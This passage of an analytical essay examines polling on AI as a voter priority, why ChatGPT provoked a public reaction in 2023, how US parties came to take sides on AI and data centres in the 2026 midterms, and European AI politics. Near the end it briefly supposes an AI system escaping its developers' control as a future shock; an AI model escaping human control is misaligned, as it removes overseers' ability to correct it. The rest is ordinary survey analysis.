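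Other pollsters give people a list of issues. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asked likely voters in closely contested congressional districts to choose the one issue that Congress should make a top priority (*Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, 2026). The news company Puck (2026) let voters choose two. AP's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* and Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) report polls that asked people to judge each issue separately.

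| Poll (2026) | What people did | AI | An issue that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Named the most important problem in their own words | 1% (all technology) | Government and poor leadership, 30% |
| Navigator Research, May | Chose one issue from a list | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| Puck, July | Chose two issues from a list | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |
| AP, October | Judged whether each goal should be a high priority for Congress | about 40% (new AI laws) | Lowering the cost of living, about 80% |
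| Pew Research Center, October | Rated how important each issue was to their vote | 44% ("very important") | The economy, 84% |

The results are compatible because the pollsters asked different questions. Gallup counts AI only when people think of it unprompted and consider it more pressing than almost everything else. When pollsters offer a list, people don't have to remember AI, but they still have to choose it over other issues. When people rate issues one at a time, they don't have to choose, and a voter can call ten issues very important. Pew's 44 percent for AI placed it only eleventh out of sixteen issues. In every format, AI is well behind the economy or the cost of living.

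The number of issues people may choose has a large effect on poll results by itself. Navigator Research's *Expanding the Battleground* (2026) asked likely voters in Alaska, Iowa, Ohio and Texas in August to pick five priorities for Congress. Government corruption was chosen by 47 percent, compared with 15 percent of voters in the contested districts, who could pick only one. The two groups of voters differ, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

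The format also affects how fast an issue seems to rise. Suppose that over a year AI moves from sixth to fifth place for one voter in ten and nothing else changes. Its share rises by 10 points on a pick-five list but doesn't change on a pick-one list or in Gallup's open question. A steep rise on a pick-five list and a flat line at Gallup can therefore both be accurate, because AI can become one of the issues people care about without overtaking the others.

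There is some evidence of the first kind of movement. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, but found it had gained more in importance over the past year than any other issue. The pollsters' lists have changed too. Navigator Research (2026) included AI on a national list of issues by December 2025, but its surveys of contested districts didn't offer AI as an answer until May 2026. Since those districts have no earlier figure to compare with the 1 percent, nobody can tell from that series whether AI's priority has risen.

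Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reports that midterm voters preferred the progressive position on AI by a double-digit margin, but that margin doesn't show how many of them voted because of that preference.

AI is a low priority outside the United States too. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), based on a survey of adults in 107 countries and areas, lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the top concerns. It covers only one round of interviews, so it can't show a trend.

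### Less room to rise, but a shorter path to votes

Low awareness and low concern have gone since 2022, while low priority remains. This pushes a forecast based on 2023 in two directions.

Awareness of AI, media coverage of it and concern about it all have less room to grow than they had in 2022, so a forecast based on the percentage increases that followed ChatGPT will probably be too high, even if the new breakthrough is more important than ChatGPT was.

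The forecast may be too low for votes and for what politicians do to win them. In 2022, a shock had to make people notice AI, then worry about it, and then care enough to change their vote. For about half the public, only the last step remains. In a simple model, the share of voters who choose a candidate because of AI equals the share who know about it, times the share of those who worry about it, times the share of the worried who put it first. With invented figures of 50, 40 and 1 percent for 2022, the result is 0.2 percent of voters. With 95, 55 and 2 percent for today, it is about 1 percent. A shock that makes the last share five times larger would raise the result to 1 percent for 2022 and about 5 percent for today. Its electoral effect would be about five times larger now, even though hardly anyone would learn anything new from it.

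Voters can also now judge politicians on a concrete issue related to AI, the building of local data centres. Pew found that 61 percent of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres near them, and only 8 percent like them. Voters can reward or punish a candidate's position on a local building project much more easily than a position on the risks of future AI systems.

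About half of Americans have been more concerned than excited about AI since August 2023, yet three years later hardly any tell Gallup that technology is the country's main problem. This is a serious objection to the idea of a shorter path, because if concern easily turned into priority, it should have started to do so by now. Perhaps people express worry when a pollster raises AI but seldom think about it otherwise. AI also has to displace other problems to become a priority. In 2026 it has been competing with high prices and a war with Iran, so the same breakthrough might rank higher in a calmer year.

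The share of Americans who name an issue as the country's most important problem can rise quickly once that issue affects their daily lives. In Gallup's polls, 16 percent named an economic issue in July 2007, and 86 percent did in February 2009, during the financial crisis. A breakthrough that people know only from the news is unlikely to cause a similar rise, but one that puts many of them out of work might, and most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. So how high the public ranks AI probably depends more on how the breakthrough affects people's lives than on how impressive it is. We can learn little about this from 2023, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed few people's circumstances by the end of that year.

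Media coverage of AI could also fall. One study that Ryazanov and colleagues review found that reporting on AI in leading English-language media declined after 2018. Public awareness is unlikely to fall much, because people don't forget that AI exists. If the next breakthrough follows a few quiet years, coverage could multiply more than it could from today's level, but the public will still have heard of AI and many people will already be worried about it.

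## How much of the reaction came from people trying the system themselves?

ChatGPT let anyone with an internet connection talk to a capable language model for free. Developers had been able to use similar models for months, but the public had hardly noticed. Many people conclude that the world reacted in 2023 more to being able to try the system than to what it could do. If they are right, a later breakthrough will cause less stir among people who already use chatbots every week, even if the gain in ability is large.

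### The model that developers already had

The people who built ChatGPT mostly support this view. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard tests differed little from those of earlier models, but that it was easier to use. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman recalls that OpenAI kept urging developers to build a chatbot on its model and that nobody quite did. A commenter on the transcript objects that OpenAI's rules had long prohibited most interesting chatbots, so developers may have had less freedom than Altman implies.

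OpenAI's staff were unimpressed. Willison (2025) quotes Greg Brockman, another co-founder, telling Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it", and OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 before reviving it in November. The staff knew better than anyone what the model could do, but they had worked with such models for years, while the people it amazed were using one for the first time. Today's public is used to such models, as OpenAI's staff were in 2022.

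But the model had also changed. OpenAI's trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of conversations, and ranked alternative replies from best to worst. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT to give replies that the second model scored highly. OpenAI illustrated the result with a question about Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. An earlier model, InstructGPT, answered as if this had happened and described how excited he was. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then described what would have surprised him if he had arrived in 2015.

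Developers also got a better model at about the same time. According to a description quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, the new model was trained on human feedback, whereas its predecessor had learned by imitating good examples. So the version developers had used for most of 2022 was probably worse at the things ordinary users notice. Nobody put the older version on a free chat page, so we can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the training. Leike told Heaven that OpenAI didn't understand what had made ChatGPT spread.

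### Public tools that people talked about less

If access alone had produced the reaction, the image generators that opened to the public in 2022 should have produced a similar one. For *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) counted English-language tweets about various AI tools from each tool's release to 26 March 2023, excluding retweets and likely bots. Dividing each tool's total by the number of days covered gives a rough comparison between tools.

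| Tool | Who could use it | Tweets | Days | Tweets a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Mainly developers | 237,190 | 1,019 | about 230 |
| DALL·E (both versions) | A waiting list, then anyone, with limited free use | 244,373 | 811 | about 300 |
| Midjourney | A small group, then anyone | 350,419 | 371 | about 940 |
| Stable Diffusion | Anyone, free to download | 230,264 | 217 | about 1,060 |
| ChatGPT | Anyone, free | 1,751,065 | 117 | about 15,000 |
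| GPT-4 | Paying subscribers and users of Bing's chatbot | 245,174 | 13 | about 18,900 |

ChatGPT drew about fourteen times as many tweets a day as Stable Diffusion, which was also free. Free access alone was therefore not enough to cause a reaction of that size.

DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, is a less clean test because its free use was limited. When it entered public testing in July 2022, users got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 a month after that, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). OpenAI dropped the waiting list in September. By 3 November, about seven months after outsiders first tried the second version, DALL·E had more than 3 million users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). By comparison, ChatGPT reached its first million users in five days.

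*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) suggests three reasons why people discussed DALL·E less than ChatGPT: more jobs depend on text than on images, AI text is harder to tell from human work than AI images are, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI brought ChatGPT extra attention. The paper does not test these explanations. The Microsoft explanation fits the second wave of interest, in January 2023, better than the first, because ChatGPT had passed a million users well before the companies announced their new deal.

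Capable systems that the public couldn't use also seem to have drawn little attention. A commenter on the Altman transcript says that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before ChatGPT and used it for research, and that the public showed almost no interest. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the low count for GPT-3. ChatGPT combined free access with a system that nearly everyone could find a use for, and neither had drawn much attention on its own.

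The GPT-4 figure fits the access argument less well. Most people couldn't use GPT-4 under its own name without paying, yet people tweeted about it more per day than about ChatGPT. The comparison is skewed in GPT-4's favor, because its average covers only 13 days of launch excitement, while ChatGPT's covers almost four months. Even so, a gain in capability clearly could hold people's attention without free access once they knew from ChatGPT what such a system was like.

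### Who joined the conversation, and when

Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied the first two months of discussion in more detail, using 3.8 million tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. They used the language model GPT-4o mini to classify each tweet as positive, neutral or negative, and to infer each user's country and occupation from their profile. On a sample of 500 tweets, its labels matched a human coder's 87 percent of the time. It identified an occupation for about 494,000 users and a country for about 716,000.

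They then matched occupations to an American database of the skills each job requires, and countries to published scores for cultural traits such as individualism. One statistical model related these skills and traits to the tone of a tweet, and another related them to how soon a user first mentioned ChatGPT.

About 51 percent of the tweets were neutral, 31 percent positive and 18 percent negative. People whose jobs required more programming joined the discussion earlier. Those whose jobs required more writing joined later and were less positive, although the differences were modest. Each additional unit of writing skill was associated with about 10 percent lower odds that a tweet was positive rather than neutral. Users in individualistic countries joined earlier but were more negative. Some events caused bursts of anger in particular groups. On 10 December, for instance, a user's description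 of making a children's book with ChatGPT and other AI tools drew a wave of criticism from writers, editors and art directors.

The discussion became more critical over these two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this mainly to sceptics joining later, rather than to enthusiasts changing their minds. In support, they gave each user a single average score and found that later joiners were less positive. This test does not compare the same person's earlier and later tweets, so it can't rule out that some enthusiasts also became less positive. The study also records when people first tweeted about ChatGPT, which may not be when they first used it. Twitter users are also not typical of the public.

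The study shows that the first weeks of contact with ChatGPT brought a lot of attention but little alarm. This matches Pew's finding that concern was flat in December 2022.

### How many people had tried it?

The best-known adoption figure is the Swiss bank UBS's estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) says UBS relied on data from the web traffic firm Similarweb, which put the average at 13 million unique visitors a day. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) gives UBS's estimate for the end of December as 57 million. Wodecki's *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (2023) reports 123 million instead of 100 million, so the figure is reliable only as an order of magnitude. If there were 100 million users,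 13 million visitors a day would mean that the average user visited on about four days in January.

Pew found that only 18 percent of U.S. adults had tried ChatGPT in 2023, although these worldwide figures can give the impression that most of the public had. The second of the five conditions therefore needs rewording to specify that most users were new to such systems, since most people had not yet used them.

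This limits how much of the public's concern can have come from trying ChatGPT. For ChatGPT's users to account for the whole 14-point rise that Pew measured by August 2023, about 78 percent of them (14 out of 18) would have had to become more concerned than excited. That is very unlikely given how positive the early users were. Some people had tried other chatbots, so the limit is a little higher, but most of the newly worried had probably only heard or read about ChatGPT. First-hand use may still have affected public opinion indirectly, through what users told other people.

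By 2026 many more people had tried a chatbot. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT had reached 44 percent. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of British adults who had ever used a language model rose from 40 percent in 2025 to 58 percent in 2026, with 35 percent using one at least weekly. In the paper's own survey of 2,002 people, 92.7 percent had used one, but the respondents were recruited online and 59 percent had a university degree, so the share of all British adults is almost certainly lower. Many of the remaining non-users see AI-written summaries in search engines. In rich countries, relatively few adults can still be as surprised by a chatbot as people were in 2022.

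Many people first tried ChatGPT after 2023. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) finds in household browsing data that ChatGPT sessions per household tripled between October 2024 and July 2025, and that about two thirds of the growth came purely from ChatGPT reaching more households. In Pew's surveys, more American adults tried ChatGPT for the first time after 2023 (26 percent) than before (18 percent), while national concern hardly changed. If trying the system reliably made people worried, concern should have kept rising, unless something else was reducing it. The 2023 reaction may have depended on so many people trying the technology in the same few weeks and being able to talk about it with each other.

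### Does using a chatbot change what people think of AI?

Miyazaki and colleagues found that people in occupations more exposed to AI tweeted about it more positively, although illustrators were strongly negative. They also found that people who posted playful conversations with ChatGPT tended to be positive. People who like a technology are more likely to try it, so these findings don't show that use reassures people.

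Suppose that 50 people are keen on AI and 50 are wary, that 40 of the keen and 10 of the wary try a chatbot, and that trying it changes nobody's mind. A survey would find that 80 percent of users are keen, compared with 20 percent of non-users, a gap of 60 points even though use had no effect. The early arrival of programmers on Twitter suggests that this kind of selection occurred in 2022.

To measure the effect, researchers would have to give a random half of a group of non-users access to a chatbot and compare the two halves later. Neither Twitter study did this, nor did the British survey. The survey does show that people can use chatbots and still worry about them. Nearly all its respondents were users, and 77 percent of respondents felt enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots while 70 percent felt worried about the risks, so at least 47 percent felt both.

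Growing concern among young adults is also evidence against the idea that people simply stop worrying about AI once they are used to it. Enock and Margetts find that younger British adults use chatbots more than older ones for every purpose they asked about. In the United States, adults under 30 became much more concerned about AI between 2023 and 2026. However, the evidence on use and the evidence on concern come from different countries, and other causes, such as fear for entry-level jobs, could explain the rise.

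When a new system is released, fewer people will be trying this kind of AI for the first time. That should reduce the attention the release gets, but it could either raise or lower concern about AI.

### Who could still have a first encounter?

Many people have still never used a chatbot. Enock and Margetts cite an estimate that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population used generative AI by early 2026. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, cites OpenAI's report that ChatGPT is growing fastest in lower- and middle-income countries. A better or cheaper chatbot could bring those countries the public reaction that richer countries have already had. The reaction would probably be slower, because people are joining over several years and most have already heard of ChatGPT.

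A new kind of system could also give people who already use chatbots something unfamiliar to try. Software agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip instead of only answering questions, are a near-term candidate. A company can offer an agent to millions of people at once, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and many of them have errands to give it. But users have to trust an agent with their accounts and money before it can do much, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT by typing a question. Users may also see an agent inside a familiar chat window as just another feature.

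Household robots would seem much more novel, but each one has to be built and sold, so they could not reach 100 million homes in two months. Most people would first see one in a video or at a neighbour's house. Seeing one might still be enough to cause a strong reaction, since most of the people who became worried in 2023 had not used ChatGPT either.

### GPT-5 and the gains that users don't see

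A person who uses a chatbot to write emails and look up facts can notice improvements only in those tasks. In the British survey, 64 percent of weekly users said they used chatbots very often for practical tasks like these. If the old system already handled nine out of ten requests well, a far better system can improve only the tenth. Most users can't see gains in research mathematics because they don't ask for proofs and couldn't judge one. Companies may block advanced cyber operations in the public version of a model, and progress in automating AI research happens mostly inside the companies. Some breakthroughs never reach the public as products. Anthropic, for example, kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in 2026.

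GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how far users' impressions can diverge from measured ability. It launched to a much larger audience than ChatGPT had, because ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then and OpenAI gave GPT-5 to both free and paying users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* promised better websites from a single prompt and better creative writing, including sustained unrhymed iambic pentameter, which few people would come across by chance.

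Many users were disappointed when OpenAI released GPT-5. The company removed older models from ChatGPT at the same time, and people who liked GPT-4o's warmer manner complained until OpenAI restored it for subscribers. On the first day, a fault in the component that chose which model answered each question also made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was.

In tests, however, GPT-5 was roughly where the trend since 2024 would have put it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released less than six months before GPT-5, was at 60 minutes. METR later found an error that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth. The tasks were mostly in software, so they measured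 little of how pleasant or useful GPT-5 was in conversation, and the results don't contradict users who found it worse to talk to.

GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4, but OpenAI had released several models in between, so regular users had already seen much of the improvement in smaller steps. They compared GPT-5 with the model they had used the day before, whereas most people in November 2022 had nothing to compare ChatGPT with.

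Some commentators and officials took the disappointment as evidence about the technology. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued that month that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong. People worried about AI risk feared that the launch would give policymakers a false sense of security and undo some of the effect of earlier, more impressive models. It is hard to tell how much the launch changed policy, because Sacks already opposed heavy regulation. The disappointment was weak evidence of a slowdown, since METR's table puts Claude Opus 4.5, released just over three months later, at 320 minutes.

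Government action depends less on first-hand use than public attention does, because officials can learn about a breakthrough from test results and briefings even if the public can't see it. But an official who judges progress by how the latest chatbot feels to use can miss the same gains that other users miss. A demonstration can partly make up for this. When Blumenthal opened the 2023 Senate hearing with a clone of his own voice, people in the room learned what the software could do without having to use it. A proof or a program that speeds up AI research is much harder to demonstrate this way.

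## Was AI outside party politics in 2023, and is it now?

The third condition is that the parties had not yet taken opposite sides on AI. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Republicans and Democrats asked Altman for much the same things.

In 2023 the United States had an *opinion gap* on AI but very little *party coding*. An opinion gap is a difference between the average views of two parties' supporters. It can exist without any politician causing it, for example because one party's supporters are older. Party coding requires party leaders to have taken opposed sides, so that voters can tell which party holds which position on AI.

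### The worried party of 2023

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited that year. The Republican share fell 9 points to 50 percent by June 2025, so it must have been about 59 percent in 2023, 13 points above the Democratic share. (Both groups include independents who lean towards the party.) The gap was about as wide in 2021, when 31 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of all adults were more concerned than excited, which implies that the Republican share was in the low or mid 40s.

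Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by 15 points both among Democrats and in the country as a whole, so it must have risen by about as much among Republicans. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the warnings that followed seem to have raised concern by similar amounts among both parties' supporters, as we would expect if neither group had a party line to follow.

Republicans were more worried about AI, but the Republican local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed were less supportive of regulating it than their Democratic counterparts in both years. A voter in 2023 would have had trouble guessing a candidate's view of AI from the candidate's party.

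Senators also worked across party lines on AI that year. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies building the most advanced models. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, co-hosted nine closed forums on AI with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

AI was outside party politics in 2023, but this had a limited effect on policy. Neither the framework nor the forums led to a comprehensive law, and Biden needed no Republican votes for his executive order. Agreement between the parties made the hearings friendlier and probably helped both parties' supporters take the warnings seriously. Without that agreement, Congress has lost a chance to legislate that it did not take in 2023.

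### How the parties took sides

Republican leaders began to take a side before the 2023 episode was over. At a rally in Iowa on 2 December 2023, Donald Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, and the 2024 Republican platform repeated the promise. He revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed another directing agencies to remove obstacles to American AI. New presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders, and Trump revoked dozens that day, so the revocation alone is weak evidence that AI had become a partisan issue. The platform is better evidence because it singled out the AI order in advance.

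Democrats took longer to find a common position. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after the state's Democratic legislature passed it. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Democrats united in opposing data centres only about a year before the November 2026 midterms.

By June 2025 the gap in concern had closed, with 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats more concerned than excited. Since 2023 the Republican share had fallen by 9 points and the Democratic share had risen by 5. These opposite shifts, like those by age, partly offset each other in the national total, which fell by only 2 points.

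Age could explain some of the change in the parties, since concern rose among young adults, who lean Democratic, and fell among older ones. But Republican concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, and no age group's fell by more than 7. If people of the same age had changed equally in both parties, the Republican fall would have been 7 points at most. The difference is small, so sampling error leaves some doubt.

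Views of the government changed much more. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024 and February 2026. The share with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats. Much of this may be due to the change of president from Biden to Trump between the surveys rather than to AI, because people tend to distrust a government run by the other party.

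The same surveys measured confidence in American companies, which did not change hands in an election. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 53 and 65 percent. This 12-point gap is better evidence that AI itself has become a partisan issue, although some Democrats may simply distrust executives who have grown close to Trump.

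A later poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC also found Democrats more worried than Republicans. Daily Sabah reported before the midterms that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About three-quarters of Democrats held that view, compared with about half of Republicans. Trump had by then argued against slowing down, saying it would give China an advantage.

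### How leaders' positions shape opinion

A *party cue* is information about where a party or its leader stands on an issue. People use party cues to form opinions on issues they have not studied, and few voters have studied AI policy.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argues that people pick up messages from politicians through the news and tend to reject those that clash with their own political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. They answer pollsters from whatever considerations come to mind first. If leaders of both parties say the same thing about an event, attentive people in both parties move towards that view together. If the leaders disagree, attentive people move apart, because each group accepts its own side's message and resists the other's.

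Experiments show how strong such cues can be. For *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous or a strict welfare plan. Without party information, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party in Congress backed the plan, they mostly followed their own party regardless of the plan's contents, but believed the contents had persuaded them.

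In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested how divisions between the parties affect people's responses to strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and an immigration bill. When people did not see the parties as sharply divided, they moved towards the side with the stronger argument. When people saw a sharp division, they followed their own party even if its argument was weak, and felt surer of their opinions. If AI policy works the same way, a test result or an expert warning that would have persuaded people in both parties in 2023 will persuade fewer of them once their leaders disagree.

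However, in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock found that when people received a real description of a policy, its content affected their views at least as much as the party cue did. Party cues may therefore sway people less on effects of AI they can judge for themselves, such as a noisy data center or a higher electricity bill, than on the risks of training a larger model.

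These experiments were not about AI, and reading a paragraph in a survey is very different from living through a year of campaigning. They are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Republican concern fell after Trump took his position, which fits the theory, but Pew's surveys do not show whether the people who became less concerned had heard what he said.

### Where Republicans and Democrats still agree

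Both parties' supporters want limits on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most Republicans and most Democrats agreed on both. But hardly anyone campaigns against human control of AI, so agreement on the aim does not guarantee agreement on a law.

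Asking voters about candidates is a somewhat harder test of whether AI is outside party politics. In a Quinnipiac University poll covered in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails for AI. Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy said they included voters of both parties.

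Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. About 4 in 10 Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters said their party was better equipped to handle it. In April 2026, a Fox News poll found that 84 percent of Republicans preferred their own party on AI. The answers each poll offered probably explain much of the difference. Fox asked which party would do better, and 97 percent of voters named one of the two (51 percent the Democrats, 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error). Many of those voters might have said "neither" if the question had invited it, so a large minority may have chosen their party without much conviction.

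Some prominent figures on the right oppose Trump's approach. Fortune (2025) reported that Hawley, who worked with Blumenthal in 2023, and other Republicans had expressed concern about the unchecked spread of data centres, which could raise electricity rates. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was a scientific consensus that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Brendan Steinhauser, who ran a Republican senator's campaign in 2014, now heads the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards. A Republican voter who is worried about AI can therefore find leaders on her own side who agree with her, which in Zaller's account weakens the president's cue.

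### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

Data centres brought AI into the 2026 midterm campaign. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and early September on ads that mentioned data centres, according to an NPR analysis of advertising data in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Candidates of both parties were running ads against them, as Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) also noted. Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026) described Trump as still the industry's most important defender.

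Republican candidates had to choose between the president and angry residents, and some changed sides. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said that his state would be the centre of AI development, then announced that it would stop issuing new data centre permits. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only" and beat him. Both candidates wanted voters to see them as opposed to data centres, and they argued about whose opposition was sincere.

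Voters also decided on data centres directly. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47 local measures on the November ballot, 21 of them in Ohio, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. The median winning share was about 77 percent. The election website Ballotpedia counted 40 wins for restrictions out of 41 measures, as cited in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

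Ballot measures like these have no candidates, so voters have less of a party cue to follow. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn the city council's rezoning of land for data centres. Trump won about three-quarters of the vote in the surrounding county in 2020, so many Republicans almost certainly voted to overturn the rezoning. But the 47 measures don't represent the whole country. They cover only about 260,000 votes, and some were on the ballot because opponents had already gathered enough signatures to force a vote.

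#### What the exit polls found

In the NBC News exit poll that Nazzaro and Frazin report, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, another 33 percent called them a "major" factor, and 76 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found big majorities against local data centres. The two networks' results may not be independent, because the polling firm SSRS surveyed tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets at once, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

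A figure of 76 percent implies a lot of Republican opposition. If Democrats received 55 percent of the vote and all their voters opposed a local data centre, the remaining 21 points would have to come from the other 45 percent of voters, nearly half of whom must have been opposed. The true share is probably higher, because some Democratic voters surely had no objection.

Other polls rank AI low among voters' concerns. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, notes that AI ranked last in several NBC exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. It also cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which less than 1 percent of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster whom Mills quotes, also found AI at the bottom of his list,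 driving 1 percent of votes. As with the polls on priority, the 56 percent and the 1 percent come from different questions, so both can be right.

The Cato Institute reports that voters who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor were more likely to have voted Democratic. In the Senate races for which it gives figures, 55 percent of voters in Ohio, 57 percent in Texas and 53 percent in Mississippi called them crucial or major. Such similar shares in three states with different politics suggest that the issue mattered to voters well beyond Democratic strongholds.

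It is much harder to show that the issue won votes for Democrats. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults. Among opponents of data centres, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Counting only those who chose one of the two, the split is about 66 to 34.

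Some of that lead would exist even if data centres had changed nobody's vote, because Democrats are more likely to oppose them. In the survey, 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans were opposed. In a hypothetical public of 40 Democrats, 40 Republicans and 20 independents, where partisans vote for their own party and independents split evenly, about 65 people would oppose data centres, as in the survey, and those opponents would favour Democrats by about 57 to 43 percent. The observed lead is larger, and opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have turned against data centres because Democratic candidates were campaigning against them.

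NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. Climate Power, a group with a stake in the issue, publicised the poll, so it deserves less weight than the network polls.

### Is the party label on data centres or on AI?

Although the campaign was mostly about data centres, the polls don't show that the parties' supporters differ over the buildings but agree about the technology.

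| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, 2023 | 46% | about 59% | 13 points, Republicans higher | Pew Research Center |
| More concerned than excited, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point, Democrats higher | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in companies, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 points, Democrats higher | Pew Research Center |
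| AI is developing too fast, before the midterms | about three-quarters | about half | about 25 points, Democrats higher | Daily Sabah |
| Oppose a local data centre, August 2026 | 76% | 52% | 24 points, Democrats higher | Talking Points Memo |
| Oppose a local data centre, before the midterms | 85% | 55% | 30 points, Democrats higher | WSHU |

Republicans and Democrats differ about as much over the speed of AI as they do over data centres. Even so, most Republicans are on the same side as most Democrats on data centres, but not on AI in general. In the April poll by Fox News, 53 percent of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

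People's reasons for opposing data centres also have little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. In the August survey, 28 percent of respondents cited environmental damage, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Lundry argues that the midterms were about affordability, and that data centres were the part of that issue voters could see. A vote against a data centre is therefore a poor guide to how someone would vote on limits on training powerful models.

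In late 2026, the parties are more divided on some AI issues than on others. They divide most clearly on whether the United States should slow down, because the president has taken a side and Democrats have moved the other way. The divide is weaker on data centres, because so many Republican candidates broke with the president, and weakest on keeping AI under human control, where most supporters of both parties want the same thing. A later shock could involve any of these issues. An AI system that escaped its developers' control might still alarm both parties, as the events of 2023 did, but a proposal to halt training in response would immediately raise the question of China and divide them.

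### Europe's different dividing lines

European politicians were at least as united on AI as American ones in 2023, and they went on to pass a law. The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. Majorities that large need votes from the centre-left, the centre-right and well beyond.

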